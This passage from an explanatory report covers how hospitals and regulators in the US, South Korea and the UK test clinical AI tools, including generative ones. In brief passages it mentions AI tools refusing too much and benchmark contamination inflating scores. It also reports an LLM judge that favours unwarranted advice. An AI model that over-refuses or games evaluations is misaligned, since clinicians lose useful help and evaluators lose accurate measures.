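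That objection is persuasive. A doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis has no use for a description of the training data, but a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert does. A committee that knew Epic's model was trained on billing codes could have asked for a test against a clinical definition. The FDA also does not review exempt software, and the nondiscrimination rule covers bias, not general accuracy. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and again with each model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

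### Testing the tool locally

The following example shows how a hospital might check the antibiotic tool's resistance warning. The hospital and its results are invented.

The hospital's analysts first run the tool on the records of 400 past bloodstream infections and compare its warnings with the culture results. They use each record as it stood when the doctor had to choose a drug. The completed record could include results that arrived a day later, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

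The tool flags 60 of the 80 resistant infections, so its sensitivity is 75%, compared with 90% in the maker's study. The analysts read through the 20 missed cases and find that 12 were patients transferred from a neighbouring hospital, whose earlier results arrive as scanned documents that the tool can't read. The tool misses every resistant infection among the transferred patients but catches 60 of the other 68, or 88%. The hospital can fix the data link or tell doctors not to use the tool for transferred patients. If the tool wrote paragraphs, clinicians would have to grade each one before anyone could count the errors, so the hospital would probably test far fewer cases.

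The next step is shadow deployment, in which the tool runs on live data but doctors do not see its output. Staff can check whether laboratory results reach the tool in time and whether it works at night and during system updates. Problems of this kind may show up within weeks, but the hospital may need months to collect enough cases of resistant infection to measure accuracy again.

Shadow deployment also allows a fairer measurement than a test after launch. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version while it was already sending alerts. Some alerts may have counted as correct because they prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after launch, which makes a large effect less likely. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on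 the alerts for patient care.

The hospital then sets the threshold, considering both how many alerts its staff can handle and how many cases the tool would miss. In the Michigan figures, the threshold that catches 60% of tested cases would flag about 51 patients a day across the hospital, about seven of whom would develop sepsis. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alert requires. A nurse might be able to take a second look at 51 patients, but 51 emergency calls to a doctor would be too many. Repeat alerts add to the workload. Wong and colleagues estimated that, unless the system silenced repeats, staff at the four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours.

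After that, the hospital launches the tool on one or two wards. This is the first chance to see whether doctors notice the warnings, whether they follow them, and whether patients get an effective drug sooner. Staff should record each time a doctor overrides the tool and why. Records from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted payment approval, which Nonalgorithmic describes, show why such a log is useful. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, but after clinicians reviewed the rest, the share rose to 84%. The clinicians had reversed more than half of the cases that the AI did not approve. (That tool helps decide on payment, not treatment, so the figures say nothing about how accurate clinical tools are.)

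Before launch, the hospital should name one person who is responsible for the tool and has the authority to switch it off. It should also write a stopping rule before anyone has a stake in the results. For the antibiotic tool, the rule might be to pause use if it ever recommends penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy, or if it misses five or more of the first 20 resistant infections. If the true sensitivity is still 88%, the second condition would stop the tool unnecessarily about one time in twelve. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, it would stop the tool about 95% of the time. Monitoring has to continue after these first cases because patients and software both change.

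### How many hospitals test, and who should?

Many hospitals skip local testing. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from their health-record supplier. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full study to a brief look at some old records.

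In October 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They were commenting on an FDA discussion paper that drew more than 500 responses with widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*).

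FDA advisers disagreed about this at a committee meeting in November 2024. Some thought responsibility might lie with manufacturers and others with the health systems that deploy the tools, according to Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*. Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, said local governance was probably more important than national governance because values are often local.

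The providers have a good argument about resources. The maker knows the model and can combine results from many customers, while a small hospital may never have enough cases. If a shadow deployment covers 2,000 patients and 3.3% develop sepsis, as in Wong and colleagues' study, the hospital will have 66 cases. A measured sensitivity of 60% would have a confidence interval of about 48% to 71%. It would also be wasteful for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same basic tests.

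A tool's maker cannot find every fault through its own testing. Epic tested its first sepsis model at three sites and reported results that held under its own definition of sepsis, but a hospital's researchers showed how poorly the model worked for their patients. Wong et al. and Patel et al. both recommend local validation. Only Epic could rebuild the model, so the hospitals that found the problem still needed Epic to fix it.

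It would make sense for the maker to show that the model works across a range of hospitals and to supply the software and instructions for a local test. The hospital would then check its own data feeds, thresholds and workflow. Small hospitals could pool their cases with similar neighbours to measure accuracy, but each would still have to check its own records. If one hospital's allergy field were empty, its neighbours' results would not show it.

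## How might the US regulator test devices that generate text?

The FDA has no guidance, draft or final, specifically for devices that generate text. Its fullest treatment is the discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which seeks comment on ideas and creates no requirements. To sell such a device, a maker must still meet the ordinary legal standards and settle the details of testing with FDA reviewers.

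### Why free text breaks the usual test

Investigators can test the antibiotic tool's resistance warning by running it on 200 patient records and counting the right and wrong warnings. The tool's only input is a patient record, so past records are a fair sample of what it will receive in use. The version that writes paragraphs also takes whatever the doctor types, and nobody has a representative sample of doctors' questions before launch. One doctor might ask which drug to start, while another might ask whether a rash in 2019 rules out ceftriaxone and then whether the patient can go home on tablets.

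The number of possible inputs is also enormous. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give more than a million combinations, even if every doctor words the question the same way. The FDA concluded that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The same question can also produce different replies. Suppose the tool recommends a dangerous dose in one in 20 replies to a particular question. A tester who asks once will miss the fault 95% of the time. The tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

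Finally, several answers may be acceptable. If three antibiotics suit the same infection, a reply that differs from the reference standard isn't necessarily wrong. A reply that names the expected drug may still omit a vital warning. Measuring how closely the reply resembles a reference answer doesn't solve this, because a one-word difference can reverse the meaning, as in "the patient has a penicillin allergy" and "the patient has no penicillin allergy".

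### From the 2024 committee to the discussion paper

The FDA took these problems to its new Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. According to the minutes, the agency's Aldo Badano described three ways to evaluate generated text. Benchmarking allows large comparisons on standard datasets, but a model may overfit to them. Expert evaluation is clinically relevant but expensive and subjective. Evaluation by another model is automated but needs careful oversight.

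The committee wanted makers to report how repeatable a device's outputs are, how often it invents information, and how frequent and serious its other errors are. It also wanted stress tests, results for different populations and settings, and information about any foundation model the device is built on. Members recognised that a maker using another company's model might struggle to supply all this. One speaker, Gabriella Waters, warned that benchmarks measure capability, not risk. Another, Keith Dreyer, doubted that comparing a generative device with an older product, as the 510(k) route requires, would be enough.

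This advice was not legally binding. On 30 September 2025, the FDA followed up by requesting comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative devices for mental health.

Many companies expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but the FDA instead released a discussion paper with 26 questions. In it, the FDA does not address whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper's ideas about testing before sale fit existing law, but some of those about monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

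Formal guidance could take years. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests grading each generative function on two axes. The activity axis describes what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on this axis, and the right-hand column of the table applies them to the antibiotic tool.

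| Position | Example from the FDA | Antibiotic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives a risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Shows local resistance rates |
| Informational, action-directing | Strongly urges the user to seek emergency care | Names a drug and dose for this patient |
| Action-taking, supervised | Prescribes a drug or starts a set of orders, with a clinician overseeing it | Drafts an order for the doctor to sign |
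| Action-taking, autonomous | Does the same with no clinician overseeing it | Places the order itself |

The consequences axis runs from limited to severe and measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank lower than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding. A function that only provides information can still rank high, and the FDA's examples include advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department.

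This resembles the IMDRF's risk grid in N41, except that N41 graded the patient's condition, while the FDA would grade the effect of an error. The difference could matter for a tool that suggests a mouthwash for a patient in intensive care, because the patient's condition is critical but a wrong suggestion would probably do little harm.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains how the FDA would judge difficult cases. An output that is specific and personal enough can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation may begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the maker would have to consider how real conversations are likely to develop. For tools that tell people when to seek care, the FDA is also considering the harm from advising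 too much care or too little. Sending everyone to hospital would avoid missed emergencies, but it would waste resources, frighten patients and teach them to ignore the tool.

The same output may also carry more risk if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist. Measurements may rank as riskier than their neutral wording suggests, because the user often has no way to check them.

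Lenz compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard. The comparison is helpful, but the activity axis covers only part of the probability. Mistakes are more likely to reach the patient when a tool drafts orders than when it displays information, because fewer people can catch them first, but the tool that drafts orders doesn't necessarily make more of them.

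A maker could place its product on the grid and still not know what to submit. Covington notes that the FDA does not say which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device.

### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA models its approach to testing before sale on the way doctors qualify. Medical students take exams on a selection of cases, rather than every case they might see, and then practise under supervision. The FDA calls its approach competency-based, and it uses benchmarking as the exam and clinical confirmation as the supervised practice.

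The law firm WSGR describes three basic areas of benchmarking (safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability) and a fourth for agentic devices, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists the ten elements within these areas. The test cases for the antibiotic tool are invented.

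| Area | Element | Possible test of the antibiotic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | Mention falling blood pressure halfway through a routine question |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Press the tool to advise on chemotherapy; check that it still answers proper questions |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Ask about an infection on which experts disagree |
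| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Include a drug interaction or a pregnant patient |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Leave out the allergy history and see whether the tool asks for it |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Give a weight in pounds, or an impossible kidney result |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Check whether a tired doctor could misread the dose |
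| Generalizability | Robustness and repeatability | Repeat and reword the same question |
| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Compare replies for patients from different ethnic groups |
| Agentic | Planning and using tools safely | Make the laboratory database return an error before the tool places an order |

The maker would choose the elements that fit the device's intended use and risk. A tool that never places orders could skip the last one. Some elements also limit each other. For example, a maker can keep a tool within its scope by making it refuse anything unusual, but the FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure.

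The device maker would set the scope, scoring rules and pass marks before testing. The adjudicators would be independent of the maker and the model's developer, and the FDA says this would also apply to a language model used as an adjudicator.

The FDA defines benchmarks as published, reusable tests, which would let reviewers compare products. But because the tests are published, a foundation model's training data may already include the questions and answers, which could inflate its score. This is known as contamination. A test also stops distinguishing between products once they all score near the top. The FDA recognises both problems, along with the risk that public datasets don't represent the patients a device will serve. According to WSGR, it asks whether outside organisations could keep test sets secret and run some of the tests. It would also allow makers to design their own tests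 for a particular device, but their results would be harder to compare.

Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. The comparison seems only partly right for benchmarking, because several of the ten elements go beyond verification and test whether the device's outputs reflect enough knowledge to be useful. Benchmarking is closer to the IMDRF's analytical validation. Lenz's stronger objection concerns pass marks, which makers normally derive from a device's design requirements. The FDA does not explain how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

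### Why test the product and not the model behind it?

Eglovitch reports that the FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device" in the configuration that its maker plans to deploy. A foundation model's good scores on medical examinations wouldn't be enough to validate a device built on it.

Two companies could build the antibiotic tool on the same model and sell very different products. The tool might retrieve this year's resistance figures from the hospital's laboratory or a national guideline from 2019, and it might display the dose in bold above the explanation or put it in the fourth sentence. WSGR lists prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface among the factors that shape a device's performance. In *Verifiable by Construction*, changing the instructions alone measurably improved how well models supported their claims with quotations.

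The FDA needs to know something about the underlying model, but the device maker often cannot supply the details. The discussion paper suggests a voluntary master file as a possible solution.

A master file is a confidential file that a supplier sends directly to the FDA. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to a system for drugs, in which a company that makes gel capsules can tell the FDA about its ingredients without telling the drug companies that buy the capsules. Under the proposal, the developer of a foundation model could file details of its architecture, training data, known failures, results on medical benchmarks, guardrails and commitments to announce updates. A device maker with the developer's permission could then refer to the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could consult it. Device makers using the same model would not each have to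 gather the same information.

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective, and might never see the file's contents. If a reviewer read in the file that the model often confuses two drugs with similar names, it isn't clear how the FDA could ask the antibiotic tool's maker to test for that weakness without revealing it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models.

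Developers of general-purpose models may also choose not to participate. They have many other customers, and the FDA acknowledges that they may have little incentive to disclose. Some might do so to attract medical companies, which would have a reason to prefer a model with a file at the FDA.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results would not show how a device performs with real doctors and patients. The FDA suggests five kinds of study to test this, and Innolitics presents them in order of increasing rigour. The antibiotic studies are again invented examples.

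| Form | Study of the antibiotic tool | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the tool on past infections and compare its advice with culture results | Whether doctors follow the advice |
| Shadow deployment | Run it on live cases and hide its replies | Doctors' reactions and further questions |
| Standardised patient interactions | Doctors use it while treating actors who follow a script | The interruptions and variety of a real ward |
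| Clinician adjudication | Specialists judge its replies in real cases | Whether patients do better |
| Prospective study | Compare new patients whose doctors do and do not have the tool | Rare errors, unless the study is very large |

The amount of evidence a device needs would depend on its intended use and risk, and the FDA has asked for advice on how to match the evidence to both. The agency does not suggest that every device would need a prospective study.

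The less demanding studies provide weaker evidence for tools that use free text than for older AI tools. A hospital's past records contain laboratory results and prescriptions, but not the questions that doctors would have typed into the tool. Testers have to write those questions, and they may write clearer ones than a tired doctor would. The FDA would let makers use synthetic data and simulated patients to support testing, but it asks how makers should account for differences from real use.

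Shadow deployment has a similar gap, because it can test only the opening of a chatbot conversation. A doctor who cannot see the first reply will not ask a second question. The method works well for a sepsis score, which the software calculates whether or not anyone looks at it. If a chatbot's advice becomes more directive as the conversation continues, the later replies could be the riskiest.

### Compared with whom?

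When a question has no single right answer, the maker needs some other standard. WSGR reports several possibilities that the FDA is considering:

- a clinical reference standard, where one exists;
- a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care;
- the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice, which Innolitics quotes the FDA as calling "a median clinician";
- the care a patient would probably get without the device, such as a doctor's unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or no intervention.

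The choice of comparator could decide whether a device passes. Suppose independent reviewers find 88% of the antibiotic tool's replies acceptable. Reviewing doctors' answers in the same way, they accept 95% from infection specialists, 84% from a typical hospital doctor and 75% from a junior doctor alone at night. The tool would be worse than the specialists, slightly better than the typical doctor and much better than the care many patients receive at night.

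A panel's consensus is the highest standard, but it may be unrealistic because most patients never see a panel. A device that only matches the median clinician would do worse than about half of all clinicians, and their patients could lose out if those clinicians deferred to it. Comparing the device with the care patients would get without it comes closest to what a patient needs to know, but the result depends on the setting. A tool that helps a small hospital with no infection specialist might do nothing for a large one, so the statement of intended use would have to specify the kind of hospital.

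A device with the same overall error rate as doctors may not carry the same risk, because a fault in the device would repeat at every hospital that used it, while one doctor's mistaken habit affects only that doctor's patients. Reviewers would therefore want to compare the kinds of error as well as the overall rate.

The FDA says the thing to test may be the human-AI team, in which case the fair comparison is between doctors with the tool and doctors without it. A tool that is right 88% of the time could improve doctors' decisions if they catch its mistakes, or worsen them if they abandon their own good decisions to follow it.

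### How many replies must clinicians read?

Serious errors are rare in a good product, which makes them hard to count. Suppose clinicians read 300 of the antibiotic tool's replies and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent replies is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

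(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". If the clinicians had found one serious error, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much doctors use the tool. The table assumes 50,000 questions a year across a hospital group, and two reviewers who each spend five minutes on every test reply.

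| Replies reviewed, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors a year at that rate | Reviewers' time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 5,000 hours |

The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent and that reviewers catch every serious error. But a tester may have produced the 300 replies by asking 30 questions ten times each. If the tool always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the test has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. If reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, a limit of 1% becomes roughly 1.2%.

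Comparing the tool with doctors takes even more work. Suppose both make serious errors in 1% of cases, and the maker wants to show that the tool's rate is no more than one percentage point higher. For an 80% chance of success, the maker would need about 1,200 replies from the tool and as many from doctors. Deliberately difficult questions would reveal faults with fewer replies to review, but they wouldn't show how often those faults occur in ordinary use.

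The FDA asks how makers should choose outcomes and sample sizes for these studies, and Lenz expects these choices to be the main challenge. The cost of clinicians' time explains much of the interest in automated evaluators. It also helps explain why the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

### What did commenters want?

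Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all sent comments.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the more detailed replies. The Chamber, a business federation, drew on feedback from device manufacturers, health systems and developers of foundation models. It supports grading risk on two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It also worries that if a slight change of wording moved a device into a category with far heavier requirements, makers would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

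The Chamber objects to the word "competency" and prefers evidence that a device performs specific tasks safely under its intended use. In practice this is close to the FDA's approach, which would choose elements according to the intended use. The tasks the Chamber lists include gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when to escalate, and all three are among the FDA's ten elements. But the word could still affect how people use a device. A doctor might trust a "competent" tool with questions nobody had tested it on, and a statement that it "chose an acceptable first antibiotic in 88% of test cases" would be harder to misread.

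The disagreement over patient-facing tools is more substantial. The Chamber doesn't want the FDA to presume that these tools carry more risk. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This is a good distinction, and the FDA could accept it without giving up its concern that patients often cannot tell when an output is wrong. When a tool prepares information for an appointment, a doctor can correct an error before anyone acts on it.

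The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Vaidya reported that hospital and physician groups want developers to take responsibility. The proposal would partly meet that demand, since the device maker would have to test the finished product even when another company built the model.

Several companies and advocates gave their views to MedTech Dive in September, outside the formal comment process. Elad Walach, who runs the imaging company Aidoc, said specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, the head of UpDoc, praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for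 health. The FDA's proposal would not provide that oversight, because it covers only products that are legally devices.

### What did the FDA clear when it cleared UpDoc?

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. In June 2026 its maker announced that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) supports the claim. But in September a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device.

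The clearance documents explain much of the disagreement. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025, after finding it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjustment. Patients can then report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

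UpDoc does not diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which requires every later change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The FDA therefore did not clear a language model to choose insulin doses.

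The evidence matches that limited role. The maker submitted software, cybersecurity and human factors testing. The summary states that "No clinical testing was performed", and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". In the human factors studies, representative patients and clinicians showed they could carry out the critical tasks safely.

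A conversational interface can still cause a dosing error. If a patient says "118" and the software records 180, even a reliable formula may raise the insulin dose when it should have left it unchanged. UpDoc reduces the danger by limiting each adjustment to 20% by default. The public documents do not report how often the interface misrecords spoken values, so outsiders cannot judge this part of the system.

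The company and the health department may be describing different things, because a product can contain a language model even if the function that makes it a medical device is a conventional calculator. The antibiotic tool's maker could copy this design by having a language model collect the patient's details and fixed rules choose the drug. If the model itself chose the drug and wrote the advice, UpDoc's clearance would be of little help, because the FDA did not evaluate that kind of output.

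Other generative products are at earlier stages. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that draft reports on chest X-rays. This designation speeds up development and review but does not authorise sale. In a pilot called TEMPO, the agency exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

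## What have other authorities asked of generative medical AI?

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) released final guidance on generative medical devices on 24 January 2025, about 19 months before the FDA published its discussion paper. The law firm Shin & Kim (2025), in a Korean-language summary, calls the guideline the first in the world. It explains how to prepare an approval application for a generative product, but it isn't law. A binding regulation under the Digital Medical Products Act determines what the application must contain. In slides for the IMDRF, MFDS (2025) said that the guideline includes case studies and advice on drafting the application.

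### What South Korea asks makers to test

The guideline covers software that diagnoses or treats disease or predicts its course. One of the ministry's examples is software that writes a personalised treatment plan from a patient's records. Another is software that detects early signs of Parkinson's disease in a voice recording and writes a summary. Software that only searches or summarises records is not a device, and neither is software that turns a doctor's spoken notes into a written summary.

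The ministry oversees a medical foundation model only when the product contains it, not when the product uses an outside supplier's model, because the supplier may upgrade that model regardless of the device maker's wishes. If the antibiotic tool's maker built the model into its product, the ministry would review both. If the tool sent each question to another company's model, the ministry would review the tool but not the model that writes the advice. This approach is realistic given what a national regulator can control, but it leaves a large part of the product's behaviour outside direct oversight.

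The maker submits two kinds of performance evidence. For analytical performance, the ministry refers to metrics for large language models, but Shin & Kim do not name the metrics. For clinical validation, it refers to clinical scoring systems such as RADPEER. The maker also has to add precautions suited to generative AI, such as having a clinician review the output.

RADPEER is the American College of Radiology's system for checking radiologists' work. A second radiologist reads the same scan and grades the first one's report. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a miss that a radiologist should usually avoid. A letter shows whether the disagreement is likely to matter clinically. The system suits free text because two reports worded very differently can both score 1. However, it relies on the second reader's opinion. RADPEER is also designed for scans,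 so the antibiotic tool's maker would have to devise its own version.

Korean companies have started with chest X-rays. In April 2025 South Korea approved its first clinical trial of a generative AI device, X-ray software from Soombit.ai (Yoo, 2025, *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*). In June 2026 Deepnoid announced that the ministry had approved M4CXR, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 device (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). The FDA had not authorised any similar tool by September 2026.

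Researchers tested Soombit.ai's KARA-CXR model without writing reference reports. Seven thoracic radiologists independently judged whether each of the model's x-ray reports was clinically acceptable, and they found the AI reports about as acceptable as reports by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

Korean radiologists have been more cautious about where to use these tools. The position statement *Artificial intelligence-driven drafting of chest X-ray reports* drew on 20 experts and 60 cases. According to jryoungw's blog post *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, the panel reached a positive consensus only for health screening. The post also argues that general-purpose language models fit poorly under device law because their intended use is unclear and there is no established way to validate free text.

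M4CXR doesn't have the first problem because it does only one job. It is also simpler to test than the antibiotic tool, because old X-rays are a reasonable sample of the images it will receive.

### What happened in the UK's AI Airlock

The UK regulator, the MHRA, has tested generative products with their makers in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and regulators try out testing methods without putting the product on sale. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the programme's reports "do not constitute formal guidance", so they create no requirements.

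The MHRA's AI Airlock pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025. The agency received 40 applications, and four companies completed the pilot. Three of them brought products that use language models: Philips's AutoImpression, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, and OncoFlow, a cancer tool used to study explanations. The Philips and AutoMedica trials, described in the agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), dealt most directly with measuring errors in text.

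#### Philips: one language model scoring another

AutoImpression writes the "impression" at the end of a radiology report, a short summary of the important findings. It was at an early stage of development, and Philips wanted more varied reports to test it on, so the company had a large language model (LLM) write 4,000 synthetic ones. An LLM then wrote impressions, and an LLM judge scored impressions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the report supports the impression).

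Two radiologists, working blind, each reviewed 70 pairs of reports and impressions and said whether they agreed with the judge's scores. Across both sets of verdicts, they agreed with 84% of the clarity scores, 78% of the groundedness scores, 75% of the accuracy scores and 65% of the completeness scores.

This is a fairly lenient test, because a person who sees a score of 8 may accept it even if they would have given a 6. The radiologists also gave their own scores on the same scale. Chance-corrected agreement with the judge was only "fair" for one radiologist and "fair to good" for the other, and agreement between the two radiologists was only fair. The MHRA suggested that a scale with three or five levels would work better.

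Some of the disagreements were systematic. The judge gave many high scores, often 9. When an impression left something out, the judge marked it down for groundedness, while the radiologists treated the omission as a fault in completeness. The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, whether or not they were appropriate. The radiologists thought some recommendations, such as surgery, went beyond a radiologist's role. A developer who used this judge to choose between versions of a product could select the one that gives the most unwarranted advice.

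Philips also tested whether the judge would find planted errors. It made 100 altered samples from real reports and 100 from synthetic ones, for example by swapping left and right or adding a "not". It made harmless changes to other reports to test whether the judge would ignore them. This is a good design because the testers know the right answer in advance. However, the main text of the case study does not give the share of planted errors that the judge caught.

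The MHRA concluded that using one language model to judge another risks "circularity", in which the judge repeats the other model's errors and biases instead of checking them independently. It called for independent validation standards and more research. A later MHRA blog post, *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), described the overall results as promising but said the judge "had some limitations".

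#### SmartGuideline: counting unsupported statements

SmartGuideline is closer to the antibiotic tool. It answers clinicians' questions using guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and some entries from the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines. The software finds relevant passages and has a language model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

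AutoMedica compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that is now old. UK doctors put clinical questions to one of the two systems without knowing which one they were using. Human reviewers checked the replies for hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the source. They classed a hallucination as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

| System | Replies | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
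|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmartGuideline, first version | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first test | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| SmartGuideline, second version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o, second test | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The improvement is large, but zero errors in 436 replies is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.7%. At 50,000 questions a year, that would be about 340 hallucinations.

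The comparison also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, 12 involved information that was correct but not faithful to the source material, eight involved wrong guideline sources, and only seven involved factual errors. Some replies had more than one of these problems. A doctor needs to know about all of them, but a true statement with a bad citation is less dangerous than a wrong dose.

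AutoMedica counted an "omission" only when the system gave no answer or wrongly said it lacked the information. A reply that named the right antibiotic but left out a warning about kidney disease would not have counted. Some of the omissions it did count depended on how the question was worded. The tool could answer a question about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

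The report's risk scores, which multiply likelihood by severity, are less convincing than the counts. GPT-4o scored 9 and SmartGuideline scored 2, but the report gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest severity score because none had occurred. A wrong dose would be just as harmful from either system, so the test supports a low score only for likelihood.

AutoMedica used automated scores to measure repeatability. It asked 1,000 questions ten times each and compared the replies. They scored 0.58 on BLEU and 0.69 on ROUGE, which measure overlap in words and phrases and give identical texts a score of 1. They scored 94% on BERT and 97% on SBERT, which use language models to compare meaning. The MHRA says most of the variation was in phrasing, which fits these figures. But the MHRA's summary describes the outputs as "deterministic", which is too strong because the wording changed between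 runs. A high average similarity also does not rule out a few replies in which only the dose changed.

The agency recommended that future guidance encourage retrieval-augmented generation. It also wanted guidance to stress monitoring after sale, because testing beforehand may not reveal rare hallucinations.

A second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, covered seven technologies, including AI clinical note-taking, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). Applications for a further Airlock on mental health opened on 23 November 2026.

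### Is an AI note-taker a medical device?

English policy has changed on AI note-takers, also called ambient scribes, which record a consultation and write it up. Under NHS guidance from April 2025, a tool that used generative AI for further processing, such as summarising, could count as a medical device, according to Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*. In October 2025 the NHS was asking suppliers to hold Class I device status to join its national registry, according to its *Latest news* page.

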